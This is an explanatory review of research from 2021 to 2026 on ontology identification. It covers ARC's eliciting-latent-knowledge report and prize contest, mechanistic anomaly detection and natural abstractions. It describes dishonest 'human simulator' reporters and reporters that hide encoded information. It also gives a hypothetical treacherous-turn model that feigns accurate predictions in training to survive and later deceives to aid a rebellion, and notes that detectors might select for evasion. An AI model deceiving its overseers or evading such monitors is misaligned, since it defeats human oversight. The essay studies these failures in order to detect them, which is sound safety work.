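# Track record of theoretical programs on ontology identification, 2021 to 2026

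## What is ontology identification, and what did the programs promise?

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of an AI system's model of the world correspond to the concepts people use. An ontology here is the set of concepts in which a person or machine represents the world. For example, a physicist may describe a room as atoms, while a person sitting in it thinks of chairs. The problem matters because people express their questions and goals in their own concepts. Anyone who wants an AI to report whether a patient is alive, or to keep that patient alive, needs to connect the word "alive" to the right part of the AI's model.

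Researchers pursued three theoretical approaches to the problem between 2021 and 2026. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, published a report on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) in December 2021 and then offered prizes for solutions. In 2022 ARC moved on to a second approach, based on formal explanations of what neural networks do. The independent researcher John Wentworth, later joined by David Lorell, worked on a mathematical theory of "natural abstractions", concepts that very different minds would share.

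### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu explained the problem with a story in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. Its core is a predictor, a neural network that takes in a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries them out. People judge how good these forecasts look, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best-looking forecast.

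Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool those too, and the authors did not want owners to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

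The predictor's computation must still reflect the theft somewhere, because it correctly forecast the picture that would follow a long chain of events, including the tampering. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this information latent knowledge. To extract it, the paper proposes adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

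The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is clumsy enough to see, and people label what happened. The hope is that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly, but two quite different reporters would pass this training.

To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, so that observing some of them changes the probabilities of the others. The human's net might contain a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have only a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator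 finds the diamond among those points and sets the human's variable to match. A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from seeing the forecast video and the actions.

Let *z* be the state of the predictor's internal variables, *v* the forecast video and *a* the actions. The direct translator computes *T*(*z*), a translation of the predictor's state into human concepts. The human simulator computes *H*(*v*, *a*), the human's own inference from the evidence. The training labels come from people who watched the video, so they are also *H*(*v*, *a*). Wherever people judge correctly, *T*(*z*) = *H*(*v*, *a*). Both reporters then score perfectly, and the data give gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, no basis for selecting one over the other. A single labelling mistake favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake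 and the translator does not. The two reporters give different answers only where people are wrong, and in those cases nobody can supply a correct label. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers when asked whether the diamond is safe. When it is safe, both reporters answer yes. When it has gone but the picture is unchanged, the simulator still answers yes and the translator answers no.

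Nobody has defined *T* in general. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot specify what the translating functions should do, or even give a precise reason to expect them to exist. They rely on the intuition that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so it should be possible to go from the first net to reality and from there to the second. This intuition is enough to recognise a blatant failure, such as a reporter that calls a stolen diamond safe, but it helps much less in recognising success.

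### Where the term comes from

The earliest written treatment of the problem that the ELK authors know of is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). It considers an agent that changes its own model of what the world is made of. Suppose programmers tell an agent that uses classical physics to keep a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are no longer basic and may not appear at all, which can leave its goal referring to nothing in its model.

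De Blanc's remedy was to look for a map φ from each state of the new model to probabilities over the states of the old one. If *U* is the old utility function, which scores states by how desirable they are, then *U*(φ(*s*)) scores a state *s* of the new model. De Blanc chose φ, together with a second map in the other direction, so that each model could predict the other's behaviour and sensor readings as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, and discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would be intractable for large models.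 Christiano and colleagues noticed that it also has the human simulator's fault. If someone rigs the sensors so that one state looks like another, the map that best matches predictions treats the first state as the second.

The ELK report credits the term "ontology identification" to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had worked on the problem long before. The older version appears in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Its example is a program with unlimited computing power that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond can be defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of ("unknown substrate"), and even if they do, they may not know how the program's model represents it ("unknown representation"). If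 the model is an arbitrary computer program that happens to predict a webcam feed well, there is no general rule for getting from its code to a count of diamonds. Rewarding the system for pictures of diamonds also fails, because it can take control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

Forcing the program to model the world as classical atoms doesn't help either. The real universe is quantum-mechanical, so the simplest purely atomic theory that fits the evidence would describe a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the result to the webcam. The program would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer. It needs to carry its goal over to the new physics instead. Arbital calls this utility rebinding, but the article gives no candidate formula for it. A practical system would meet the same problem long before it discovered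 new physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### ARC's narrower version

Christiano and colleagues used "ontology identification" more narrowly, for the special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's model, and the main task is to find the correspondence. They consider a model produced by gradient descent, whereas de Blanc considered an agent revising its beliefs, but they think this is mostly a difference of framing.

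A more consequential change is that ARC wanted right answers only where the right answer is unambiguous. The Arbital article also considers borderline cases, such as whether a diamond-maker should count carbon-14 as carbon, which it compares with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Under ARC's standard, an AI that represents the world as constantly changing fields might be asked whether this is the chair that stood here a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should answer yes. If someone has swapped it for a lookalike, the AI must not claim that it is the same chair. ARC set aside the question of how many atoms one can replace before a chair becomes a different chair. ARC also had no formal definition of what a model "knows", and did not expect to have one until someone had solved the problem.

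They distinguished several ways in which the two ontologies might fail to match:

- The AI's concepts may lie at a lower level. It thinks in atoms where people think in solid objects and fluids, or in vibrating strings where people think in the particles of standard physics. The authors found this a useful picture and a good source of simple examples, but thought it unlikely to be how things turn out.
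- The AI's concepts may lie at a higher level. It might make long-range predictions from unfamiliar principles about memes and societies, without ever representing what an individual person believes or wants.
- The mismatch may be "messy", with no clean relation of higher to lower, and with internal structures that a person would hardly recognise as concepts at all.

The messy kind worried the authors by far the most, and they gave existing language models as an example. Researchers who look inside such a model find some structures they recognise and many they do not. The authors said they did not know whether these models mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet, or whether part of the computation has no short explanation and models will become harder to understand as they improve. They thought the two equally possible.

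Christiano and colleagues were just as unsure how much a solution would help. They could not tell whether ontology identification made up "50% or 5%" of what remained of ELK, so even a complete solution could have left most of ELK unsolved. Real predictors might do more than inference in an unfamiliar net. For instance, they might contain learned processes that do their own learning or pursue goals, which the report treats as a second family of difficulties.

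### What the three programs promised

The ELK report sought a training method that gets a model to report what it knows, however gradient descent has shaped its internals. The method had to add little to the cost of training or running the model and leave its ordinary performance intact. It also had to meet a worst-case standard, under which a proposal fails if anyone can describe one plausible situation where it produces a bad reporter. The authors chose such a strict test because they feared that a method that works on AI of about human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They also hoped the test would be quick, since refuting an idea on paper takes far less time than running an experiment. Christiano put the odds that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

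The Alignment Research Center's second program tried to avoid translation. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) starts from a collection of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. The method looks for an explanation, based on the predictor's weights, of why it forecasts a steady picture of a diamond in those cases. The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. The method then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the picture predicted for a new plan. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms does not, so the usual explanation fails and the method raises an alarm. The method only has to detect that the picture has an unusual cause, so nobody has to locate "diamond" in the predictor's ontology.

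This plan needs an exact notion of explanation. ARC's candidate was the heuristic argument, a reasoned estimate that treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Even with such a notion, researchers would still have to work out how to use explanations to sort normal cases from abnormal ones, and how to find explanations for real networks. ARC wrote at the outset that there was "a good chance" that finding explanations for real networks would prove impossible, by this plan or any other.

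Wentworth started from a more hopeful guess about the world. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which introduced the project in April 2021, proposes that the information about a system that matters far away from it is much simpler than the system itself, and that these simple summaries are the concepts people typically use. It also proposes that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same concepts. Wentworth's standard illustration, repeated in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only the gas's energy, volume and number of particles help to predict it, whether the one predicting is a human physicist, an alien or a superintelligence.

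If most human concepts resemble temperature in this way, messy mismatches should be rare among the concepts that matter. Wentworth's other main argument, from the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, is that a baby learns what "apple" means from one or two examples, while a learner that treated every way of sorting one-megabyte images as equally likely would need something like two to the power of a million examples. Children must therefore begin with strong expectations about what a word can refer to. This is a persuasive argument that people share such expectations with one another, but a network with a different design may not have them. A commenter on *The Plan* made the related objection that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts only for a mind built like ours, and those are closer to what people want an AI to care about than the temperature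 of a gas.

The practical promise was a way to choose what an AI pursues. Researchers would first understand abstraction well enough to read a network's concepts reliably. They would then find a suitable target among those concepts and "retarget the search", which means rewiring the AI's internal planning process to pursue that target. This assumes that the AI contains such a process and that someone can find it. Along the way, Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in any environment and write them in a standard format, so that researchers could check the hypothesis against the real world.

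### What counts as success

Programs like these produce several kinds of results, and the kind matters more than the number of papers. In the list below, a derived prediction is a claim about a network that follows from a program's theory and could have turned out false.

- A sharper problem statement tells later researchers what a solution would have to do. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the ELK report, claims mainly this: many possible approaches, and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.
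- A theorem is certain under its assumptions. Whether any real network satisfies them is a separate question.
- A derived prediction tested on random or toy networks shows that the theory describes some computations correctly. A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so success there cannot show that anyone has matched a machine's concepts to human ones.
- A derived prediction tested on trained networks puts the theory at risk on the systems it was meant for.
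- An experiment that a program merely inspired may be valuable, but it does not test the theory. ARC, for example, invited researchers to plant a hidden trigger in a network and then detect the inputs that set it off. A detector that uses no heuristic arguments could do this well, and its success would leave ARC's account of explanation where it was.

A confirmed prediction may not be about ontology identification. For example, a better estimate of how often a network produces a rare output is useful, but it does not show which of the network's concepts corresponds to "diamond".

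The programs also differed in how easily their claims could be refuted. Under the ELK report's worst-case standard, a counterexample only had to be plausible, "regardless of how likely that is", so the counterexamples did not forecast what real predictors would be like. Wentworth did make a forecast, saying on AXRP that he expected researchers to find natural abstractions inside neural networks, provided they "have the math" and know how to use it. Until the math specifies what to look for in a given network, a failed search can always be blamed on the researchers.

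## What did the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report and prize produce?

The ELK report is mostly a series of proposed training methods, each followed by a situation where the method would produce a dishonest reporter. In early 2022 ARC invited the public to add to the series and paid for the best entries. Neither the report nor the contest produced a method that ARC thought would work in every case, but together they showed that a wide range of ideas fail for a few underlying reasons.

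### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their way of working as a game. A builder proposes ways to train an honest reporter, and a breaker looks for ways they could go wrong. A round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor might work inside and how the people who label the data think.
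3. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training might produce instead.
5. The builder may object that the test case is implausible or contradicts itself, and may ask for more detail in order to show this.

If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another test case; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy. To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the right answer. The best evidence of this knowledge is that the model correctly predicts what people will see as a result of an event while denying that the event took place.

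The builder's first ideas concerned the training data. A person would operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. If the camera software had a hundred weaknesses, the operator might exploit one while an observer checked three others and found nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would then be penalized. However, training could produce a reporter that simulates a more diligent human who checks all hundred. It would pass every test but still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

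The builder next proposed using AI assistants to teach people what they don't know. The breaker answered that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than any process people can follow. For example, a network that explains why a protein folds as it does could take much more compute to train than one that only predicts the shape. ARC wanted a method that adds little to the compute needed for training, so it could not count on having enough AI assistance to teach people everything the network knows.

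The last idea of this kind was to give people the best available model directly, by searching for the changes to a person's own Bayes net that would most improve their predictions. The breaker replied that the best net for prediction might contain nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict the video perfectly but be unable to say whether the diamond was still there. In the report, this objection leads to the problem of ontology identification, because even with excellent data and help, people would still have to find their own concepts in an unfamiliar model.

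### Penalties on bad reporters

If the two kinds of reporter give the same answers in training, the builder has to tell them apart by how they work. Christiano and colleagues considered adding a penalty to the training objective. Let *E*(*R*) be the errors that a reporter *R* makes on the training questions, and let *C*(*R*) be its complexity, roughly the length of its shortest description. Training then minimises

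*E*(*R*) + λ*C*(*R*),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since *E* is zero for both reporters, the simpler one wins whatever the value of λ.

The translator may be simpler than the simulator when the predictor is small, but more complex when the predictor is large. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. A translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, but this may get more complex as the predictor grows. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the simulator takes 100,000 units to describe and the translator takes one unit for every 100 variables in the predictor. The translator would then be simpler only if the predictor had fewer than 10 million variables.

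| Variables in the predictor | Complexity of translator | Complexity of simulator | Reporter that training selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | Direct translator |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | Either |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Human simulator |

Past 10 million variables, the penalty selects the wrong reporter. The builder can postpone this by training a separate reporter for each question, because a translator for one question is shorter, while a simulator needs the whole human model to answer any question. If this makes the translator 100 times shorter, the crossover still occurs, but at 1 billion variables.

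The translator need not grow in this way. To make the growth plausible, Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor represents the world in terms of physics. The translation gets longer as the predictor's basic units change from solid bodies to molecules, then to atoms, then to fields. They admit that the example isn't realistic and that the growth could not continue forever, since the physical world is only finitely complex. But they think translation could already be complicated for existing networks.

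**Computation time.** *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats a penalty on computation time as more promising. A human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while a translator might just look the answer up. In a predictor with 10^13 variables, a lookup might mean consulting a great many of them, so size again works against the translator. But the translator also has an advantage that can grow with the predictor, because the predictor has already done the difficult reasoning and the translator can reuse the results.

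The breaker replies that the training questions may not require much difficult reasoning. Some problems are practically impossible, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but neither reporter can solve those, so including them would not separate the two. The builder needs questions that take the simulator a lot of computation and the translator little. Christiano and colleagues had no reliable way to generate such questions but could not rule one out, and left it as a direction for further research.

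**Dependence on downstream variables.** The predictor computes what will happen before it computes what the camera will show, so the forecast video is the last ("most downstream") thing it computes. A human simulator needs that video, but a translator can read the earlier variables that represent the diamond itself. The builder therefore penalises a reporter for the amount of computation the predictor must do before the reporter can answer. A second penalty, on the reporter's own computation, stops it from reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that rips long after the theft. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips.

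In the counterexample, a careful thief first tampers with the camera so that nobody will notice anything, then steals the diamond only if the theft can go undetected. When the thief tampers with the camera, the predictor has not yet computed whether the diamond will be stolen, but it has already computed what people will believe. A reporter can answer earlier, and so incur a smaller penalty, if it only has to establish that either the diamond will be safe or people will think it is, but it will then report that the diamond is safe when it isn't.

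**Working with many predictors.** A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that means nothing in a differently organised predictor. A simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to testing someone who claims to translate Chinese with a recording that is secretly in Japanese. An honest translator would be confused, but a fraud would keep translating as fluently as before.

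A bad reporter can get the best possible score on this test by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other, so that it works with exactly one predictor. Memorising even a large predictor may not require much information, because some large things have short descriptions. For example, a physical simulation can contain an enormous number of atoms that all obey the same few laws, so the reporter needs to memorise only the laws.

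The report's last main penalty is for inconsistent answers. People might notice that a reporter reports tampering in an obvious case but reports none in a nearly identical case where the tampering is hidden. Christiano and colleagues replied that a bad reporter could learn to make up answers that pass whatever checks people can apply. They called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

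The researchers came away encouraged. At first they thought the central difficulty was finding any training objective that favors the translator. By the end, several penalties seemed able to handle the simplest form of the counterexample, and they no longer knew whether they faced a fundamental obstacle or only a collection of technical ones. They hoped either to make significant progress or to have a clear sense of the difficulty by the end of 2022.

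### The contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. An entrant had to describe a training strategy that survived every counterexample published so far, so that defeating it would require a new assumption about the world. Any such proposal would earn $5,000. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not already considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break, with intermediate sums for other useful contributions.

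To define the task more precisely, ARC listed nine features of a hard case. Most of them restate the report's own counterexamples, often with no upper limit on how badly things can go. Others concern tampering, which may leave no trace that people could find and may not recognisably resemble the kinds they can detect. ARC also told entrants that it suspected better data alone would not be enough, and that a solution would probably have to examine the reporter's structure as well as its answers.

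*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of those people, although it lists only seven different names. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he could not accept the money because he sat on ARC's board.

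The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC never paid the $50,000 prize. The 32 prizes came to $250,000, or about $7,800 each, which is much closer to the minimum than to the sum reserved for an idea that was both new and strong.

A prize meant only that a proposal had survived the counterexamples ARC had listed, not that ARC believed it would work. ARC published a further counterexample for each of the main families of winning proposals. It also said that many interesting submissions had not met the condition for a prize, and that its standards had shifted somewhat between the two halves of the contest.

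Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC was surprised by how often different people proposed the same thing. This overlap is only weak evidence that there are few natural ideas to find, because all the entrants had started from the same report and list of counterexamples.

### What people proposed

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. A human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, so rewarding variation should favour the translator. But a simulator can vary its answers by treating the predictor's internal state as a random number and using it to choose among the possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers then change with the state without revealing anything about the diamond. ARC had already listed a similar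 counterexample, so it gave the best of these proposals honorable mentions.

The same kind of counterexample defeats many other proposals. In the invented example above, with 100 million variables, a simulator needs 100,000 units and a translator needs 1,000,000. Disguising the simulator might add 50,000, for a total of 150,000, which is still far less than the translator needs. Since ARC's rules let the breaker make this gap as large as they like, adding a fixed amount to what the simulator needs can't be enough. A successful proposal would have to make cheating harder as the predictor grows.

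The largest group of winners, 16 individuals or teams, proposed **a reporter that is useful to another AI**. In the most common version, a second model reads the reporter's answers and tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. True answers about hidden events should help it, while a simulator's answers omit those events. But a reporter can also encode information for the second model. It could use an arbitrary convention to choose between wordings of the same answer, or to make up answers to questions that people cannot check. ARC thought a reporter could always do this, and gave only honorable mentions to proposals that failed because of it.

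Better versions allowed only short answers and checked them against one another for consistency. ARC's counterexample supposed that a reporter could hide its code in details that nothing else determines, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions solves only part of the problem, because whenever tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering took place. ARC acknowledged that its counterexample required a substantial extra assumption, since such a code might be too difficult to compute, so it awarded these proposals prizes.

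Marks proposed that a reporter should be continuous, meaning its answers should change only a little when the world changes a little. For example, in a series of thefts, a thief might cover the camera with a fake picture in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth theft, the picture goes up between two frames of video. Almost nothing has changed since the ninth, and a translator's answers hardly change either, but a simulator's answer switches from reporting a theft, as it did the first nine times, to reporting that the diamond is safe.

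To use this, the builder must measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. The breaker supposes that the predictor describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes the facts it describes, so the honest translator is now the one whose answers jump. The builder could require the predictor to use a smoother representation, but even then, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

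Abram Demski suggested using the reporter to define causal interventions. Given a hypothetical such as "suppose the diamond were gone", the procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer that the diamond is gone. It then reruns the rest of the predictor's computation and asks the reporter other questions. People judge whether the answers make sense together. If the reporter is a translator, the change affects the predictor's actual representation of the diamond, so the consequences should be sensible.

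ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one small part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If that part has changed, the reporter decodes the change as a description of the hypothetical and answers as a human would if told to suppose it. The procedure selects this change because it is the smallest that works, and the answers that follow are perfectly coherent.

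Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and, jointly, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas proposed training **a sequence of reporters** for increasingly strong predictors. For a very weak predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, so the first reporter is honest. If each predictor differs only slightly from the last, updating an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it with a simulator. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each update is small.

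This fails if the predictor acquires a fundamentally new way of representing the world. ARC's example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, on which small patterns called gliders travel. A predictor can track either cells or gliders. It could start by giving the glider method a weight of 1 per cent and increase it smoothly. The reporter can't change as smoothly, because it needs a complete translator for gliders even at 1 per cent. If a human simulator is simpler than that translator, training adds the simulator instead. The reporter is then honest only about what the predictor knows in its old concepts.

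ARC was less sure of its case against proposals to **compress the predictor's state**, from "P", an anonymous entrant, and from Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer. The entrants wanted to keep enough information to answer questions while discarding whatever would reveal the video, and therefore what people will believe. ARC replied that the best possible compression would involve simulating a human. The simplest way to do this requires listing every possible world, and ARC did not know whether there is a way that takes less computation. It conceded that the idea seems to make cheating harder.

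### Was the standard too strict?

In April 2022, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, said ARC was unlikely to settle for an easier problem until it found a counterexample that revealed a fundamental reason why the original was impossible. He said ARC had some basic intuitions about why ELK ought to be solvable, and would probably continue until something refuted those intuitions or it had gone a long time without tangible progress. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* reprints his explanation.

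A reader replied to Xu that this was a mistake and excluded the most promising approaches. Training data always fit many models. Choosing among them requires an assumption about their structure, which a method can't make if it has to work for every possible model.

The contest results fit this objection. Each penalty relies on a structural assumption, such as that translators are shorter, faster, or more closely tied to one predictor. In each case the breaker won by describing a predictor for which the assumption is false. But ARC did not require success on every conceivable model. The predictor had to know the answer in some plain sense, and entrants were allowed to argue that some of the nine features were impossible or could not occur together. An entrant could therefore rely on a structural assumption after showing that it must hold. The published counterexamples suggest that no entrant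 did this with an assumption strong enough to solve the problem, but they don't prove that no such assumption exists. The objection explains the failures well, but it doesn't show that the worst-case problem is unsolvable.

Another exchange shows a drawback of the worst-case standard. Some entrants had proposed to detect a human simulator by checking whether another model could easily adapt it to predict human behaviour. ARC replied that training might produce an obfuscated simulator, scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could adapt it to anything. A reader objected that strong obfuscation takes a great deal of computation. In one experiment, obfuscating a simple function of 32 inputs had taken more than 23 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes of code. ARC answered that if obfuscation multiplies the computation a program needs by some constant, however large, a sufficiently large gap between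 the computation needed for simulation and for translation will still exceed it. The reader accepted that this was enough to defeat the proposal under the worst-case standard, but still expected detection to succeed in practice. Both may be right, because the standard rejects methods that might work well on any network that anyone actually trains.

Christiano and colleagues expected the failed strategies to give experimenters a set of techniques to combine and test, even if no worst-case solution was found. ARC's method was poorly suited to identifying the most promising of these techniques, because it checks only whether a failure is possible.

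*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who criticised the project from the opposite direction. ARC's problem concerns knowledge that gradient descent has put into a network. Soares expects the most dangerous gains in ability to come suddenly and from a source other than gradient descent, much as human technology came from culture and not from genetic change. A reporter that had worked until then could become unable to read the system's concepts. A reporter that kept up would have to be extremely capable itself, and someone would have to keep *it* honest. If his forecast is right, even a method that met ARC's standard could fail when people needed it most. The counterexamples in the report and the contest are not evidence for or against that forecast.

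### What remained

Part of the contest's value was recruitment. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post that encouraged people to enter, ARC held it mostly to find researchers it might hire. ARC said a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and it was willing to reward ideas it already knew.

Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher, later judged that little of the work on solving ELK was particularly useful, and that much of it reinvented existing methods. His examples were sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a concept from a few of a network's internal values, and causal interchange interventions, which move internal values from one run of a network to another to see their effect. Some of the prize-winning ideas clearly resemble these methods. Several entrants wanted to limit how many of the predictor's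 variables a reporter can read, and Demski wanted to test a reporter by altering the predictor's state. But ARC and its entrants also added an explicit adversary, the human simulator, and argued in each case how it could pass the test. McGrath thought it would be better to embed the problem in a practical project, such as extracting new scientific knowledge from AlphaFold, the protein-structure model.

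For ontology identification, the contest produced a more exact statement of the problem and a collection of refuted or doubtful solutions. It did not produce a procedure for finding "diamond" in an unfamiliar model, or a derived prediction about real networks. The most useful finding is probably a requirement that many proposals failed to meet: dishonest reporting must become harder at least as fast as translation does.

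In 2024 the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in the ELK report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". It did not list these approaches, but it excepted a few that were somewhat related to ARC's newer work on formal explanations. One likely exception is a suggestion, in an appendix to the ELK report, that it might be possible to tell a translator from a simulator by the reason its answers are consistent. A translator's answers are consistent because they all describe one real world, while a simulator's are consistent because they all come from one model of a human. ARC's next program, mechanistic anomaly detection, applied a similar idea to the predictor.

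## Why did ARC turn to mechanistic anomaly detection, and how far did it get?

By late 2022 ARC had stopped trying to translate the predictor's concepts and had moved almost all its effort to mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags cases where a model gives its usual output for an unusual internal reason. In the vault example, MAD checks only whether the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason.

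In replies to readers, ARC described the change as giving up on the easy options. It had tried penalties first because they required no philosophical groundwork or complicated new machinery. ARC also saw a practical advantage in anomaly detection, because experimenters could study hard cases of it in existing models, which don't provide hard cases of ELK.

### The usual reason

The diamond normally appears on camera because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, which small jolts can't dislodge. If a thief swaps in a fake, that explanation no longer holds. Even a perfect replica would not restore it, because the theft involves a huge disturbance that someone has engineered to leave the same arrangement behind. ARC suggested that if anyone did keep the diamond on camera for the usual reason, one could define that as not stealing it.

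Let *f*(*x*) be a number that measures the model's output in case *x*, such as how safe the diamond looks in the forecast. On a set of trusted cases, *f* varies around its average, E[*f*]. Given a new case *x*\*, the task is to determine how much of *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation among the trusted cases, and how much comes from something new. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which is meant to find strange inputs, MAD is meant to find strange processing, even when the input looks ordinary.

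This would sidestep ontology identification, because the trusted cases pick out the concept of a safe diamond indirectly, as whatever normally produces such pictures.

ARC hoped that the same method would catch a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. Mark Xu discussed this use of MAD in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). ARC's example is a model that predicts videos but secretly aims to maximise the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because it has concluded that its survival depends on doing so, then gives false predictions after deployment to help a robot rebellion. Its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos during training, but with its strategy during the rebellion. If a detector could tell these two causes apart, the developers could shut the system down, check the case by a slow method they trust,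 and retrain the model on it. A reader worried that such retraining might select for models that don't set off the detector.

### A plan in three parts

Defining explanations formally and finding them for real networks became its own research program, the theory of heuristic arguments. In late 2022, ARC spent about a third of its research time on the rest of the plan, using an explanation to judge a new case.

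ARC proposed several exercises for testing a detector. One uses two sensors in the Game of Life. In the training cases, the second sensor detects a live cell 200 steps after the first because a single glider has travelled between them. In the test cases, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing by coincidence. The readings are identical, so the detector has to find the difference in the model's computation. In another exercise, a language model writes a story in which a character answers a question wrongly, either because the model can't answer it or because the story implies that the character can't. Researchers have since tried detectors on language models, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports good results on only some tasks.

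ARC proposed a cautious rule for judging new cases. The diamond may appear on camera for many reasons, and a few may involve tampering even in a carefully chosen training set. The developers pick a small number ε larger than the share of bad reasons in training. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect could then be the complete set of good reasons, so a new case passes only if every such set explains it.

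The following example uses invented numbers. With ε = 0.5%, a set of reasons must account for at least 99.5% of the training cases.

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of training cases | Can a set leave this reason out? | New case of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 60% | No | Passes |
| A thief cannot open the door | 39.7% | No | Passes |
| A guard stops the thief | 0.2% | Yes | Flagged |
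| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.1% | Yes | Flagged |

The rule catches the tampering even though nobody has labelled it, but it also raises a false alarm about the guard. Lowering ε to 0.15% would fix this, because a set could then leave out the tampering but not the guard. But no choice of ε would prevent a false alarm about a defence that never occurred in training, because its share is zero. ARC recognised that its detector might "work too well" and flag a clever new defence as readily as a tampered camera.

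A reader objected that the important cases typically involve new solutions. If no drug has cured a cancer before, for example, nobody can say that a new drug cures it for the normal reason. ARC replied that catching deception would be useful even when no new solution is involved, and that it could say little about the harder problem before solving the simpler one.

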